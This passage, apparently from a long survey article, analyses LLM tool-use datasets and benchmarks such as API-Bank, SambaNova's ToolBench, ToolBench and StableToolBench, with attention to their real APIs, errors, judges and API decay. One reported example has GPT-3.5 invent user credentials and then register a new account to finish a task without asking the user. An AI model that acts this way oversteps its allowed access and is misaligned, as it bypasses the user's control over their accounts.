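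In the other, a user planning a road trip from New York to Los Angeles next week asks about severe weather in cities such as Chicago, Denver and Las Vegas. The model requests the current weather, which can't answer a question about next week. It also puts four city names in one request, and the service returns data for a Denver in New York State. The response gives the state and the coordinates, but the model tells the user that Denver is misty and 17°C. A language model simulating the weather service would most likely have returned data for Denver, Colorado, and the mistake would not have come up.

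## Was it fair to say that the early datasets lacked real APIs and multi-tool tasks?

Besides APIBench and ToolAlpaca, Qin and colleagues criticized two other datasets from 2023. *API-Bank* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could use 53 everyday functions, such as setting an alarm or booking a hotel. *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a collection of eight tools called ToolBench. Two months later, Qin and colleagues gave the same name to their own, unrelated dataset. Xu and colleagues worked at SambaNova Systems, so the earlier dataset can be called "SambaNova's ToolBench" to avoid confusion.

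Qin and colleagues had four complaints about what these datasets covered:

- APIBench and ToolAlpaca had no real-world APIs, and APIBench, API-Bank and SambaNova's ToolBench covered only a small range with little variety.
- Every instruction involved a single tool, while a complex task may need several tools over several rounds.
- The datasets often assumed that the user had already picked out the right APIs, which isn't feasible when there are thousands.
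- The researchers behind APIBench and ToolAlpaca didn't run the calls, so their data had no real responses.

The complaints about narrow range and missing execution were largely fair. Whether the others were fair depends on what counts as a "real-world API" or a "tool". Qin and colleagues used both terms inconsistently and were partly wrong about API-Bank.

### The comparison of five datasets

Qin and colleagues supported their criticism with a table, which looks like this in the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024:

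| | ToolBench | APIBench | API-Bank | ToolAlpaca | SambaNova's ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world APIs | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Real calls and responses | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-tool tasks | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| API retrieval | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Multi-step reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tools | 3,451 | 3 | 53 | 400 | 8 |
| APIs | 16,464 | 1,645 | 53 | 400 | 232 |
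| Instances | 126,486 | 17,002 | 274 | 3,938 | 2,746 |
| Real API calls | 469,585 | 0 | 568 | 0 | 3,926 |
| Average reasoning traces | 4.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |

An earlier version of the paper listed zero real calls for SambaNova's ToolBench, despite a tick for real responses, and marked it as lacking retrieval. Qin and colleagues changed both entries before publication. Some other numbers are still doubtful. For example, the paper lists 17,002 instances for APIBench, but Patil and colleagues reported 16,450.

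### API-Bank

The first version of API-Bank, from April 2023, was a test and included no training data. Li and colleagues wrote its 53 functions themselves. Sixteen add, delete, modify or look up four kinds of calendar entry (reminders, meetings, agenda items and alarms), so the 53 functions are less varied than they might seem. Functions that need stored data use small databases that start with ten items each. Changes to the data last for the whole conversation, so a model that adds a reminder can look it up later. ToolAlpaca's simulated calendar could not guarantee this.

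ChatGPT drafted the conversations, and people checked them. About half of the drafts didn't make it into the dataset. Li and colleagues then ran the calls and replaced the responses ChatGPT had generated with the actual ones.

The conversations have three levels of difficulty. In 214 of them, the model receives the documentation for the functions it needs. In another 50, it receives only the documentation for a search function, `ToolSearcher`, and has to find the other functions it needs. The remaining 8 involve longer tasks that require planning. To book a meeting, for example, the model has to exchange the user's name and password for an access token, pass the token to `AddMeeting`, and check the entry with `QueryMeeting`. These figures add up to 272, although the paper's abstract gives 264 and Qin and colleagues give 274.

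In one of the longer tasks, GPT-3.5 had to add an item to a user's agenda but didn't know the user's login details. It made up a username and password instead of asking. When the login call was executed, it failed because the database had no such account. GPT-3.5 then found the function for registering users, created the account, and added the item there.

*API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presented a larger version that December. *Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) lists it with 73 tools. *API-BLEND* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) reports 314 test dialogues with 753 calls, and a separate training set of about 1,800 dialogues. The test tools can be run, as in the first version, while the training dialogues are generated. Qin and colleagues could not have known about this version when they first drew up their table, but they kept the old figures in the 2024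 publication.

### SambaNova's ToolBench

Xu and colleagues asked whether open models could match GPT-4 at using tools without much human effort. Their eight tools include the weather service OpenWeather, a home search, a trip-booking tool, Google Sheets, a simulated household and a robot. The tools range in size from WebShop, a shopping environment with 2 functions, to Google Sheets, with 108. Xu and colleagues ran the models' calls and scored the results, so a model could succeed with calls that differed from the reference solution.

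Xu and colleagues made the training data from templates. A developer wrote requests with blanks in them, along with the matching calls, and a program filled the blanks with random values. This took about one day per tool. They then trained each model on all eight tools together, and at test time gave it instructions and a few relevant examples. With all of these aids, LLaMA-30B went from 0 to 87 percent on the home search but reached only 2.9 percent on Google Sheets. A Google Sheets request might be to change the price of beef to 10, and the model has to find that the price is in cell C2 before it can call the function.

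The 2,746 instances in Qin and colleagues' table match the sum of 795 test cases and 1,951 demonstrations, not this training data. The demonstrations are worked examples that a model can consult while answering, and 1,733 of them are for WebShop and its two functions. Qin and colleagues described their table as a comparison of instruction-tuning datasets, but for both API-Bank and SambaNova's ToolBench they counted material made mainly for testing. The instance counts are therefore a poor measure of how much training data each project offered.

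### Were the APIs real?

Every dataset in the table has the same mark for real-world APIs and for real calls and responses, though a dataset can have either one without the other.

If "real-world" means that the API exists outside the research project, APIBench should have a tick, because developers load published models with those lines of Python. API-Bank's tick is harder to justify by this standard, because Li and colleagues created its functions to simulate everyday services. SambaNova's ToolBench is mixed, since Google Sheets and OpenWeather are real products but the household is a simulation.

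Qin and colleagues gave REST APIs as their example of real-world APIs, so they may have meant web services. By that definition, APIBench's cross is correct, because its calls load a model into a Python program and don't send a request to a remote service. But API-Bank's functions are also Python code, called by name within the test system. Neither definition explains why API-Bank has a tick and APIBench a cross. The marks make sense only if the row records whether the researchers ran the calls.

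ToolAlpaca's cross is fair under any of these definitions, because ChatGPT invented its functions and wrote the responses. The complaint about variety is also fair. APIBench's many APIs all load machine-learning models, and the other two datasets that Qin and colleagues criticized for poor variety have only 53 and 232 functions.

### Did every task use one tool?

It is fair to say that APIBench lacked multi-tool tasks, however a tool is defined, because each request has one call. For the other datasets, it depends on whether a tool means a single function or a group of functions.

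In Qin and colleagues' own dataset, a tool is a group of APIs. By that definition, they were right that ToolAlpaca and SambaNova's ToolBench lacked multi-tool tasks. In SambaNova's ToolBench, for example, a home search never involves the trip-booking tool.

These tasks can still be long. Basu and colleagues measured the average number of calls per task in the test sets of several datasets:

| Test set | Average calls |
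|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca | 1.38 |
| Qin and colleagues' ToolBench, single-tool | 2.28 |
| Qin and colleagues' ToolBench, multi-tool | 2.55 and 2.91 |
| SambaNova's ToolBench, home search | 7.01 |
| SambaNova's ToolBench, trip booking | 9.45 |

The trip-booking tasks use only one tool but need more than three times as many calls as the multi-tool tasks in the dataset meant to improve on them. The trip-booking tasks give practice in choosing and ordering functions, but not in carrying information from one service to another.

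The table wrongly gives API-Bank a cross for multi-tool tasks. It lists 53 tools and 53 APIs for API-Bank, so each function counts as a tool, and booking a meeting takes three of them. Even if each group of functions counted as one tool, the task would need two, because Li and colleagues put `GetUserToken` under account management and `AddMeeting` under schedule management. It would have been fair to say that API-Bank had few multi-tool tasks. Li and colleagues generated most of its dialogues from functions of the same type and designed only eight tasks to test planning.

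The figure of 1.0 reasoning traces for ToolAlpaca is also wrong if a trace is a step or a call. Tang and colleagues' records average 1.66 steps, and 36 percent of them have at least two calls, so the average number of calls must be at least 1.36. Qin and colleagues didn't define "trace" in their table, so it could mean something else. But their figure of 2.1 for API-Bank is the number of calls divided by the number of conversations, and the same calculation for ToolAlpaca can't give 1.0. An average of one step would also contradict ToolAlpaca's tick for multi-step reasoning.

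### Did the user choose the tools, and did anyone run them?

ToolAlpaca does give the model the right tool in advance, so the model only has to choose among that tool's functions. By contrast, the table lists retrieval for APIBench because Patil and colleagues also tested Gorilla with retrievers.

API-Bank deserves the same credit. Its search function was already in the April version, and 50 of the conversations were written to test it. GPT-3.5 made 54.64 percent of its calls correctly when it had the documentation from the start, and 40.74 percent when it had to search. Searching a pool of 53 functions is much easier than searching thousands, so Qin and colleagues had a reason to want a larger test. In most of their main experiments, however, they also gave the models the correct set of APIs, and they tested their retriever as an additional setting.

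The complaint about execution is the most straightforward, and it is true of both APIBench and ToolAlpaca, although ToolAlpaca at least has simulated responses.

### How later papers repeated the criticism

Some later papers repeated the criticism less accurately. *TPTU-v2* (2023) describes Gorilla's APIs as "not real-world APIs and with poor diversity", but repeats ToolAlpaca's description of its own APIs as real-world. These labels should be reversed, at least if "real-world" means that the API exists.

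In *API-BLEND*, Basu and colleagues changed the complaint from a single tool to a single API call. They wrote that ToolAlpaca, APIBench and SambaNova's ToolBench only have scenarios with one call, but this is true only of APIBench. Their own measurements, including the 9.45 calls for trip booking, contradict the claim. They also wrote that a language model simulates the API calls in both ToolAlpaca and APIBench, but APIBench has no responses to simulate.

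A year later, Elder and colleagues, a team that included Basu, softened this claim, writing that ToolAlpaca and SambaNova's ToolBench have queries that "invoke a single function, potentially multiple times". They allowed for several steps but still confused a function with a tool. Xu and colleagues state that each goal in the home search requires multiple functions.

*Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) instead gives the early data too much credit in one respect. It correctly lists APIBench's entries as real, callable Python functions. But it also credits the Gorilla dataset with "closed-loop execution", meaning that the model acts on the results of its calls, although that dataset's one-call records contain no results. Single-tool tasks persisted after the criticism, making up 14,295 of the 17,540 tasks in Zhang and Zhu's own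 dataset.

The shared name has also caused confusion. *ToolGate* (2026) describes Qin and colleagues' ToolBench as including a "classic task set" of eight tool environments, among them OpenWeather, VirtualHome and WebShop. Xu and colleagues had collected those tools for SambaNova's ToolBench.

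## How did ToolBench bring in 16,000 real APIs?

Qin and colleagues wanted a dataset that used real services and included tasks needing several tools. They took their APIs from RapidAPI, where one key lets a developer call thousands of services. ChatGPT then wrote instructions that required these APIs, solved them with real calls, and judged which solutions had worked. The resulting dataset, ToolBench, has 126,486 solved instructions and 469,585 real calls. They used it to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and named the result ToolLLaMA.

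### Collecting the APIs

RapidAPI sorts its tools into 49 broad categories, such as sports, finance and weather, and into more than 500 narrower collections, such as database APIs. For each API, Qin and colleagues copied the name, description, parameters, example code and an example response. They dropped APIs that failed, responded slowly or returned useless output. This left 16,464 APIs in 3,451 tools, less than a third of the APIs they started with.

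ToolBench relied on whatever documentation the developers had written. One tool, EntreAPI Faker, generates random data for testing software. Its function for a random longitude is called "Longitute", and the documentation describes its two limits as the highest and lowest *latitude*. Training on documentation with mistakes like these prepares a model for real services, but ChatGPT also had to write the training data from the same documentation.

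Real responses could also be very long. For each API, ChatGPT selected fields to leave out, based on an example response. The system removed those fields from any response longer than 1,024 tokens (pieces of text) and, if the result was still too long, kept only the first 1,024. Qin and colleagues report that the shortened responses people checked kept the important information. Cutting off a long list this way could still easily remove the entry the user had asked about.

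### Choosing the APIs before writing the request

To create tasks, Qin and colleagues sampled a few APIs, gave ChatGPT the documentation, and asked for ten requests that would use them. Because they started from the APIs rather than the requests, even obscure APIs get some requests, and each request comes with a list of the APIs it is meant to need.

The prompt included three expert-written examples, drawn at random from a set of 12 for single tools or 36 for several tools. Each request had to be at least thirty words long, use two to five APIs and contain concrete values for their parameters. The researchers discarded requests for which ChatGPT listed APIs that weren't in the sample.

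| Group | Source of the sampled APIs | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | One tool | 87,413 |
| I2 | Two to five tools from one category | 84,815 |
| I3 | Two to five tools from one collection | 25,251 |

In the two multi-tool groups, each tool contributed at most three APIs. A collection can include tools from different categories, so I3 has the most varied combinations.

Qin and colleagues first considered combining tools at random, but most tools on RapidAPI are unrelated. A random draw might include a cricket news service, a list of chemical elements and a temporary email tool, and hardly anyone would need all three for one task. Tools with the same label are more likely to be related, but people may still not use them together. For example, two weather tools may do the same job, so a user would need only one.

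The prompt's examples, which were meant as ideal requests for ChatGPT to imitate, show how forced the combinations could be. In one, a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe asks for cat facts and basketball news as inspiration, plus a hotel in Houston for a party. In another, the user asks for cricket articles about the health benefits of sport, along with the chemical elements associated with exercise. In a third, the user asks for local hotels, although none of the four available tools involves hotels.

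ChatGPT also had to invent values, such as addresses, to put in the request. ToolAlpaca's simulated services could accept almost any plausible value, but a real service may reject a made-up one. When the request already contains every value, the model has less need to take one from an earlier call's response. A ToolBench task can therefore involve three tools and four steps without any call depending on another, unlike the task of finding Marine Day and adding it to a calendar.

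Each task also has only one user message, so the user never adds a missing detail, changes their mind or asks for something else after the answer.

### Searching for a solution

For each request, ChatGPT received the documentation of all the sampled APIs, including any the request didn't need. At each step, it wrote a thought, chose an API and filled in the parameters, and the system ran the call. Two extra functions let it finish with an answer or give up.

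ReAct, the usual method at the time, follows a single line of reasoning, alternating between thoughts and API calls until the model stops. Qin and colleagues found that one mistake often led to more, for example when a model kept calling an API in the same wrong way. Even GPT-4 often failed to find a solution with this method.

They used a depth-first search instead. When the model gives up on a path, the system goes back to an earlier point, shows the model what it has already tried there and asks for something different. Suppose a user asks for the date and meaning of Marine Day, and the holiday service accepts only two-letter country codes and numeric identifiers. The search might go like this:

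```text
0  Request: date and meaning of Marine Day, 2024
├── 1  getHolidays(country="Japan")  → error
│   └── 2  Give up, return to 0
└── 3  getHolidays(country="JP")  → 15 July, identifier 17
    ├── 4  getHolidayDetails(name="Marine Day")  → error
    │   └── 5  Give up, return to 3
    └── 6  getHolidayDetails(id=17)  → description
        └── 7  Final answer
```

If it followed a single line of reasoning, the model might repeat the first call until it ran out of attempts. The search instead finds a solution at node 7. Only the successful path (0, 3, 6, 7) goes into the training data, so the model isn't trained on the two errors or on how the search got past them.

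Many depth-first methods generate several options at each step and rank them before continuing. Qin and colleagues skipped the ranking because it would have taken many extra calls to ChatGPT and the first option was usually the best. If the model never abandons a path, the search needs no more calls than ReAct.

When the search rewinds the conversation, it can't undo what a call has done. That doesn't matter when the model is looking up a holiday, but if call 1 had booked a hotel room, the booking would still exist after the system returned to 0.

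Before building the full dataset, Qin and colleagues compared the search with ReAct using ChatGPT. Because the search makes more calls, they also ran ReAct repeatedly until it had made as many, and counted a task as passed if any run succeeded.

| Method | I1 | I2 | I3 | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one run | 37.8% | 40.6% | 27.6% | 35.3% |
| ReAct, repeated at equal cost | 49.4% | 49.4% | 34.6% | 44.5% |
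| Depth-first search | 58.0% | 70.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |

The search helped most with multi-tool tasks. The researchers then ran it on all roughly 197,500 instructions and kept the 64 percent that passed.

### What counted as a pass

ChatGPT judged the solutions as well as writing them, and its instructions were generous. If a request was impossible, giving up counted as a pass. Giving up on a possible request also counted if the model had tried all the APIs and received nothing useful. *EcoAct* (2024), which presents a method for agents to choose tools as they work, gives a simplified formula for the pass rate:

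pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

Suppose the judge labels 30 of 100 tasks unsolvable, and the model solves 35 of the other 70. The pass rate is 65 percent, although the model solved only half of the solvable tasks.

This affects the comparison between the two methods. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran ChatGPT three times with each method on the same 200 single-tool tasks. The judge called 23 to 40 tasks unsolvable after a single line of reasoning, but 54 to 68 after a depth-first search. It counted 16 to 20 tasks as solved with the first method and 17 to 22 with the second. The search had a much higher pass rate mainly because the judge called more tasks unsolvable. Many APIs had stopped working by then, which probably helps explain why so few tasks were solved with either method.

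Guo and colleagues then built a more stable test. They kept the 765 of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks that three language models judged solvable by vote, stored or simulated the responses of unavailable APIs, and used GPT-4 as the judge. ChatGPT scored 63.0 percent with the search and 46.6 percent without it. The search does seem to help, but this comparison doesn't adjust for the extra computation it uses.

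*AnyTool* (2024), which presents another system for using RapidAPI's tools, reports a stricter review in which people kept only 632 of the 1,100 tasks. They kept up to 71 percent of the tasks in the single-tool sets but only 38 percent in I3, so the tasks meant to test the most varied combinations of tools were the least likely to be solvable. In a separate check of how well models judge solutions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 96.5 percent of solutions and GPT-3.5 on 73.9 percent. Qin and colleagues had reported 87.1 percent agreement for their ChatGPT judge.

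### Tests on unfamiliar tools

Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on new instructions for tools in the training data, new tools from the same categories, and tools from new categories. The table shows pass rates from their paper and from Guo and colleagues' more stable test, all with depth-first search. The models are from 2023, so the scores are mainly useful as evidence about the training data.

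| Test | ToolLLaMA, original | ChatGPT, original | ToolLLaMA, stable test | ChatGPT, stable test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1, new instructions | 57.0% | 54.5% | 44.5% | 60.3% |
| I1, new tools | 61.0% | 65.0% | 48.9% | 67.1% |
| I1, new categories | 62.0% | 60.5% | 49.6% | 66.2% |
| I2, new instructions | 77.0% | 75.0% | 31.9% | 51.3% |
| I2, new categories | 77.0% | 71.5% | 50.8% | 59.1% |
| I3, new instructions | 66.0% | 62.0% | 53.6% | 73.8% |
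| Average | 66.7% | 64.8% | 46.6% | 63.0% |

In the original results, ToolLLaMA slightly outperformed ChatGPT, the model it had learned from, but only with the search. With ReAct, it scored 29.0 percent and ChatGPT scored 40.2 percent. In the stable test, ToolLLaMA was well behind ChatGPT even with the search.

The claim that ToolLLaMA can handle unfamiliar tools has better support. In both tests, it did at least as well on new tools and categories as on new instructions for familiar tools. ChatGPT's scores suggest that the sets with new tools may have been easier, but if ToolLLaMA had mostly memorised its training tools, it should have fallen much further behind ChatGPT on the new ones. In the stable test, its gap to ChatGPT on single-tool tasks was 15.8 points with familiar tools, 18.2 with new tools and 16.6 with new categories. These differences are small for sets of about 160 tasks.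 However, all the tools came from RapidAPI, and ChatGPT wrote all the requests in a similar style.

### Finding the right APIs

In these tests the models received the APIs that ChatGPT had been given when it wrote the request. Qin and colleagues also trained a retriever to find the relevant APIs among all 16,000. They scored its top five results with NDCG, a measure that reaches 100 when the most relevant APIs come first. Their retriever averaged 84.9, compared with 45.4 for an OpenAI model and 17.0 for BM25, the word-matching method from the Gorilla experiments. The retriever did worst on I2, at 77.9, perhaps because tools in the same category are hard to tell apart.

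ToolLLaMA passed 67.3 percent of tasks with the retriever's top five APIs and 66.7 percent with the APIs the requests were written for. Qin and colleagues suggest that the retriever sometimes found better APIs than the original ones. This is plausible because the marketplace has many similar services, but the difference is too small to show it.

ToolLLaMA did much worse in a later test, reported in *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), where it used a general-purpose retriever to find its tools before starting each task. It completed only 11.2 percent of the 765 tasks in the stable test, even with two attempts at each. The retriever, the judge and the simulated responses all differed from those used in 2023, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from retrieval.

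### Transfer to APIBench

Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench without further training. They compared it with the version of Gorilla trained to read documentation:

| Site | ToolLLaMA, own retriever | Gorilla, BM25 | ToolLLaMA, correct document | Gorilla, correct document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 16.77% | 15.71% | 88.80% | 89.27% |
| Torch Hub | 51.16% | 50.00% | 85.88% | 93.01% |
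| TensorFlow Hub | 40.59% | 41.90% | 88.62% | 94.16% |

ToolLLaMA and Gorilla scored about the same with retrieved documents, but ToolLLaMA had the advantage of a trained retriever. Gorilla scored slightly higher on HuggingFace and clearly higher on the other two sites when the models were given the correct document. Gorilla's result on Torch Hub is hard to interpret because Patil and colleagues had reported a lower score, 67.20 percent, for the same setting.

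ToolLLaMA could evidently read documentation for a very different kind of API. But APIBench requests need only one call, so the test provides little evidence of whether ToolBench's multi-tool tasks helped.

### Errors in the requests and solutions

The automated check by Iskander and colleagues, which flagged 84.0 percent of ToolBench's records, found every kind of fault more often there than in ToolAlpaca:

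| Fault | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Request lacks necessary details | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Parts of the request don't fit together | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Tools can't fulfil the request | 18.2% | 12.7% |
| Parameters don't match the request | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Necessary calls are missing | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Some calls are unnecessary | 45.1% | 15.9% |

Requests with unrelated parts were over five times as common in ToolBench, as expected when ChatGPT has to use whichever tools it is given. One request in the test set asks for classic films and soundtracks for a family movie night, then for the latest versions of three programming languages for a cousin. In another example, the user wants to create a temporary email address and read its latest message, but the tools can only list email domains and fetch a message by its identifier.

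The automated check was fairly accurate on 50 ToolBench records that the researchers had annotated by hand. About one in nine of its flags was a false alarm, and it missed 5 percent of the faulty records. Correcting for both gives an error rate of about 79 percent. Some of these faults are minor, since an unnecessary call may only waste time.

Iskander and colleagues also measured how much the errors matter for training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on different parts of ToolBench and tested it on 420 tasks that they had checked and, where necessary, repaired:

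| Training data | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 random records | 35% |
| 10,000 records with sound requests | 49% |
| 10,000 records with sound requests and calls | 52% |
| The full training set of 73,000 records | 45% |

The cleaner records came from ToolBench, so they can't have covered more APIs than the full dataset. Training on them still produced a better model, which suggests that ToolBench's errors reduced the benefit of its size. Most of the improvement over training on random records came from removing bad requests.

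In *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) went further and replaced the solutions. GPT-4 screened 62,147 of the requests, kept 23,903 and solved them again with checks at every step. The open model Qwen-2.5-7B completed 76.2 percent of the stable test after training on 11,765 of the new records, and 59.9 percent after training on 73,423 original records. Cleaning may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-4 is also a better teacher than ChatGPT.

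### The cost of keeping only solved tasks

Ma and colleagues also built a test of 910 tasks in which an earlier call contains a deliberate error. Qwen-2.5-7B corrected 35.4 percent of the errors before it was trained on ToolBench and 9.1 percent afterwards. The researchers attribute this drop to training only on successful solutions. The rate fell only for wrong parameters and API names in single-tool tasks. In multi-tool tasks, it rose slightly, from 21.3 to 25.8 percent.

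Successful solutions can also contain errors. Polyakov, Alimova and colleagues (2025), in *ToolReflection*, found ToolBench records in which the model gets one error after another and never fixes the call. A model trained on these records may learn to ignore error messages. Polyakov and colleagues tried to filter out such records, but every API reports errors in its own format, so they had to use a language model to find the records.

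Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models*, used the discarded branches of the search as training data. They took each point where a successful path and a failed one split, and paired the good step with the bad one, which gave them 69,393 pairs. In the Marine Day search, for example, call 3 is better than call 1, and call 6 is better than call 4. They first fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on successful paths, then used 8,202 of the pairs to make the better step in each more probable relative to the worse one. The average pass rate rose from 53 to 65 percent, and the average search fell from 32.06 steps to 22.62. But they counted any final answer as a pass unless it contained words such as "sorry", so the higher rate doesn't show that more of the answers were correct.

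### ToolBench as a source in 2026

Two 2026 projects use ToolBench's requests but not ChatGPT's solutions. *ParaTool* (2026) describes generating eight new solutions per request with open models, then choosing among the successful ones in a knockout contest that favors coherent reasoning and few steps.

Yue and colleagues took 4,471 of their 10,906 fine-tuning tasks from ToolBench, along with 8,665 of their 16,384 reinforcement learning tasks. Several language models working together wrote the solutions for fine-tuning. The resulting model, ParaAgent, has 4 billion parameters and completed 59.9 percent of the test tasks, compared with 11.2 percent for ToolLLaMA on the same tasks.

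Yue and colleagues also reused ToolBench's real API responses. To avoid the cost and instability of live services, they trained a language model to simulate tools. Requests and responses from ToolBench make up 105,877 of the model's 241,949 training examples.

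## Why do so few real APIs end up in training data?

Qin and colleagues collected 53,190 APIs for ToolBench and kept 16,464, about 31 percent. Later projects lost similar or larger shares. For the Toucan dataset, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025, *TOUCAN*) collected descriptions of about 2,800 MCP servers. They kept 871 that they could reach over the internet and use without credentials for another service. Trial calls then revealed faulty tools in many of these, which left 495 servers, about 18 percent of the original number.

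*APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) retested ToolBench's surviving APIs for its own dataset. Zhang and Zhu gathered 49,937 APIs, half of them from RapidAPI, and checked them every week while building their dataset.

| Collection | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 53,190 APIs | 16,464 | 31% |
| APIGen, starting from ToolBench | 16,464 APIs | 3,539 | 21% |
| Toucan, remote access without credentials | about 2,800 servers | 871 | 31% |
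| Toucan, trial calls | 871 servers | 495 | 57% |
| Zhang and Zhu | 49,937 APIs | 3,571 | 7% |

These shares aren't strictly comparable. One MCP server can offer many tools, and Liu and colleagues also dropped working APIs that take no parameters, to get harder examples. Even so, the 3,539 APIs in APIGen are 7 percent of the 53,190 that Qin and colleagues started with, the same share that Zhang and Zhu kept.

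### Broken services and poor documentation

Many listed APIs don't work. Qin and colleagues found some on RapidAPI that returned "not found" errors, internal errors or a web page's source code instead of data. MCP directories have the same problem. Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 servers from two public registries in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, and only 76 accepted. The sample is small, but it included both popular and obscure servers.

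Other APIs work, but nobody could write a sensible request from their documentation. *ToolGrad* (2025), which reuses ToolBench's APIs, mentions names such as "test_v5" and "test_for_test", presumably left over from developers' experiments. Liu and colleagues discarded APIs whose documentation their program had parsed incorrectly, and rewrote descriptions that were too unclear to use. Zhang and Zhu repaired some incomplete documentation by calling the APIs and examining the responses.

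This cleaning produces better training records, but it also removes some of the reason for using real APIs, because a model trained on the tidiest services gets little practice with confusing ones.

### Logins, payment and usage limits

Of the 76 servers that Sohail reached, 63 required a login and only 7 listed their tools without one. The other 6 failed after connecting. Most of the login requirements came from Smithery, a company that uses the same login system for all the MCP servers it hosts. One Smithery account may give access to many servers, so a determined researcher could probably use more than 7.

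Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked beyond the registries with search engines for internet-connected devices. They found 7,973 live servers, of which 41 percent required no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, so open servers often have little worth protecting and may add little to training data. One server that did hold valuable data gave access to a company's customer database, with over 5,000 records, which had been left open by mistake.

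A developer can sign up for one service in a few minutes, but signing up for thousands is much harder, especially when the process involves forms or a payment method. *ToolFactory* (2025), which presents a system for turning API documentation into tools, gives this as the reason for choosing only APIs that need no key. Zhang and Zhu's remaining APIs also need no key. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues acknowledge that their own rule may exclude important services, such as the workplace app Notion and the code-hosting site GitHub.

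RapidAPI's single key avoids much of the sign-up work, but the services can still charge for calls or limit how many a user can make. Making training data takes an unusually large number of calls, and anyone repeating ToolBench's nearly half a million would need high quotas.

The APIs that pass filtering are therefore mostly free and public, which also affects the subjects they cover. In Zhang and Zhu's dataset, finance accounts for 14.25 percent of the APIs and travel for 0.22 percent, or about eight. Travel services often involve accounts and payments, which may be why so few remain, but Zhang and Zhu don't give the shares before filtering.

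### Changing answers, private systems and real actions

A free, working API can still be awkward to use if its answers change. Today's exchange rate will be wrong tomorrow, so researchers can't store one answer and grade later attempts against it. This is partly why Qin and colleagues used a language model as a judge. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues had a model rate each of Toucan's tasks for "stability", meaning whether the tools would return the same output at another time or place. Selecting tasks with high ratings would favor dictionaries and calculators over live prices.

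The filtering figures exclude private company systems, because these were never on a public marketplace. Elder and colleagues point out that the APIs businesses rely on are often proprietary and hard to share. Counting them would make the share of real APIs in training data much smaller than 31 or 7 percent.

The most serious obstacle is that some API calls change things. A researcher can request the weather in Paris 200 times without doing harm, but 200 hotel bookings would cost money and take rooms from other guests. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the model attempts the same task many times, often badly. Some services offer test accounts, but someone has to set up each account and restore its data after every attempt.

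As a result, the tools are strongly biased towards looking things up. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues chose 25 servers by hand to represent different subjects, and most of them search, calculate or return reference information. They include two weather services, a dictionary, a film database, a search tool for medical papers and an Airbnb server that finds listings and shows their details. Exceptions include a server that controls a web browser and another that runs code, but few of the 25 would let a model practise changing someone's records.

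### Working today, broken next year

An API can pass every check and then fail a few months later. Its developer may change a parameter, start charging or stop running the server. This was a problem well before language models used tools. *Benchmarking Web API Quality* (2019) revisited 15 public endpoints selected in 2015, including ones from Apple and the BBC. Two had disappeared for good during the original experiments, and more were inaccessible by 2018.

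In early 2024, Guo and colleagues checked what had happened to ToolBench's APIs since the dataset's release the previous year. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a call for each API, and a program sorted the responses by keywords:

| Result of the call | APIs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Error in processing the local documentation | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection, timeout or rate limit | 2,426 | 14.7% |
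| Access refused | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Problem with a parameter | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other | 248 | 1.5% |

Guo and colleagues overstate the decay when they conclude that 55.6 percent of the APIs were unstable. The second row of the table counts faults in the local copy of the documentation, which they later fixed, and doesn't show whether the services themselves still worked. The share of APIs still working was therefore between 44 percent, if none of those 4,247 worked, and 70 percent, if all of them did. GPT-4 may also have caused some of the parameter errors by writing bad calls.

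Even at the lower estimate of the damage, old and new test scores were no longer comparable. When Guo and colleagues reran ToolBench's test on single-tool instructions with depth-first search, ToolLLaMA's pass rate fell from 57.0 to 34.0 percent and ChatGPT's from 54.5 to 53.2 percent. ChatGPT now scored higher than ToolLLaMA, although the unreliable judge may have contributed to the reversal.

API decay does less harm to recorded training examples. A model can still learn from a 2023 record how to read documentation and use a response, even if the service has closed. But researchers can no longer send new requests to check or extend the record, and they can't use the API for reinforcement learning, which needs fresh responses to whatever the model tries.

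### Stored and simulated responses

Guo and colleagues' remedy, StableToolBench, puts a substitute server between the model and the APIs. When a call arrives, the server handles it in this order:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same API with the same arguments.
2. If there is none, it tries the real API.
3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response from the documentation and up to five stored examples of real calls.

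The server then stores the new response, so an identical call gets an identical answer next time.

The more calls the server has already stored, the less this relies on simulation. With only ToolBench's original records, the server had responses for about 12 percent of models' calls. After Guo and colleagues added the calls from many further experiments, it had responses for about 97 percent of calls from the older models whose calls were already in the collection, and for between 76 and 91 percent of calls from newer models. Different models word their arguments differently, and even a small difference keeps a call from matching a stored one.

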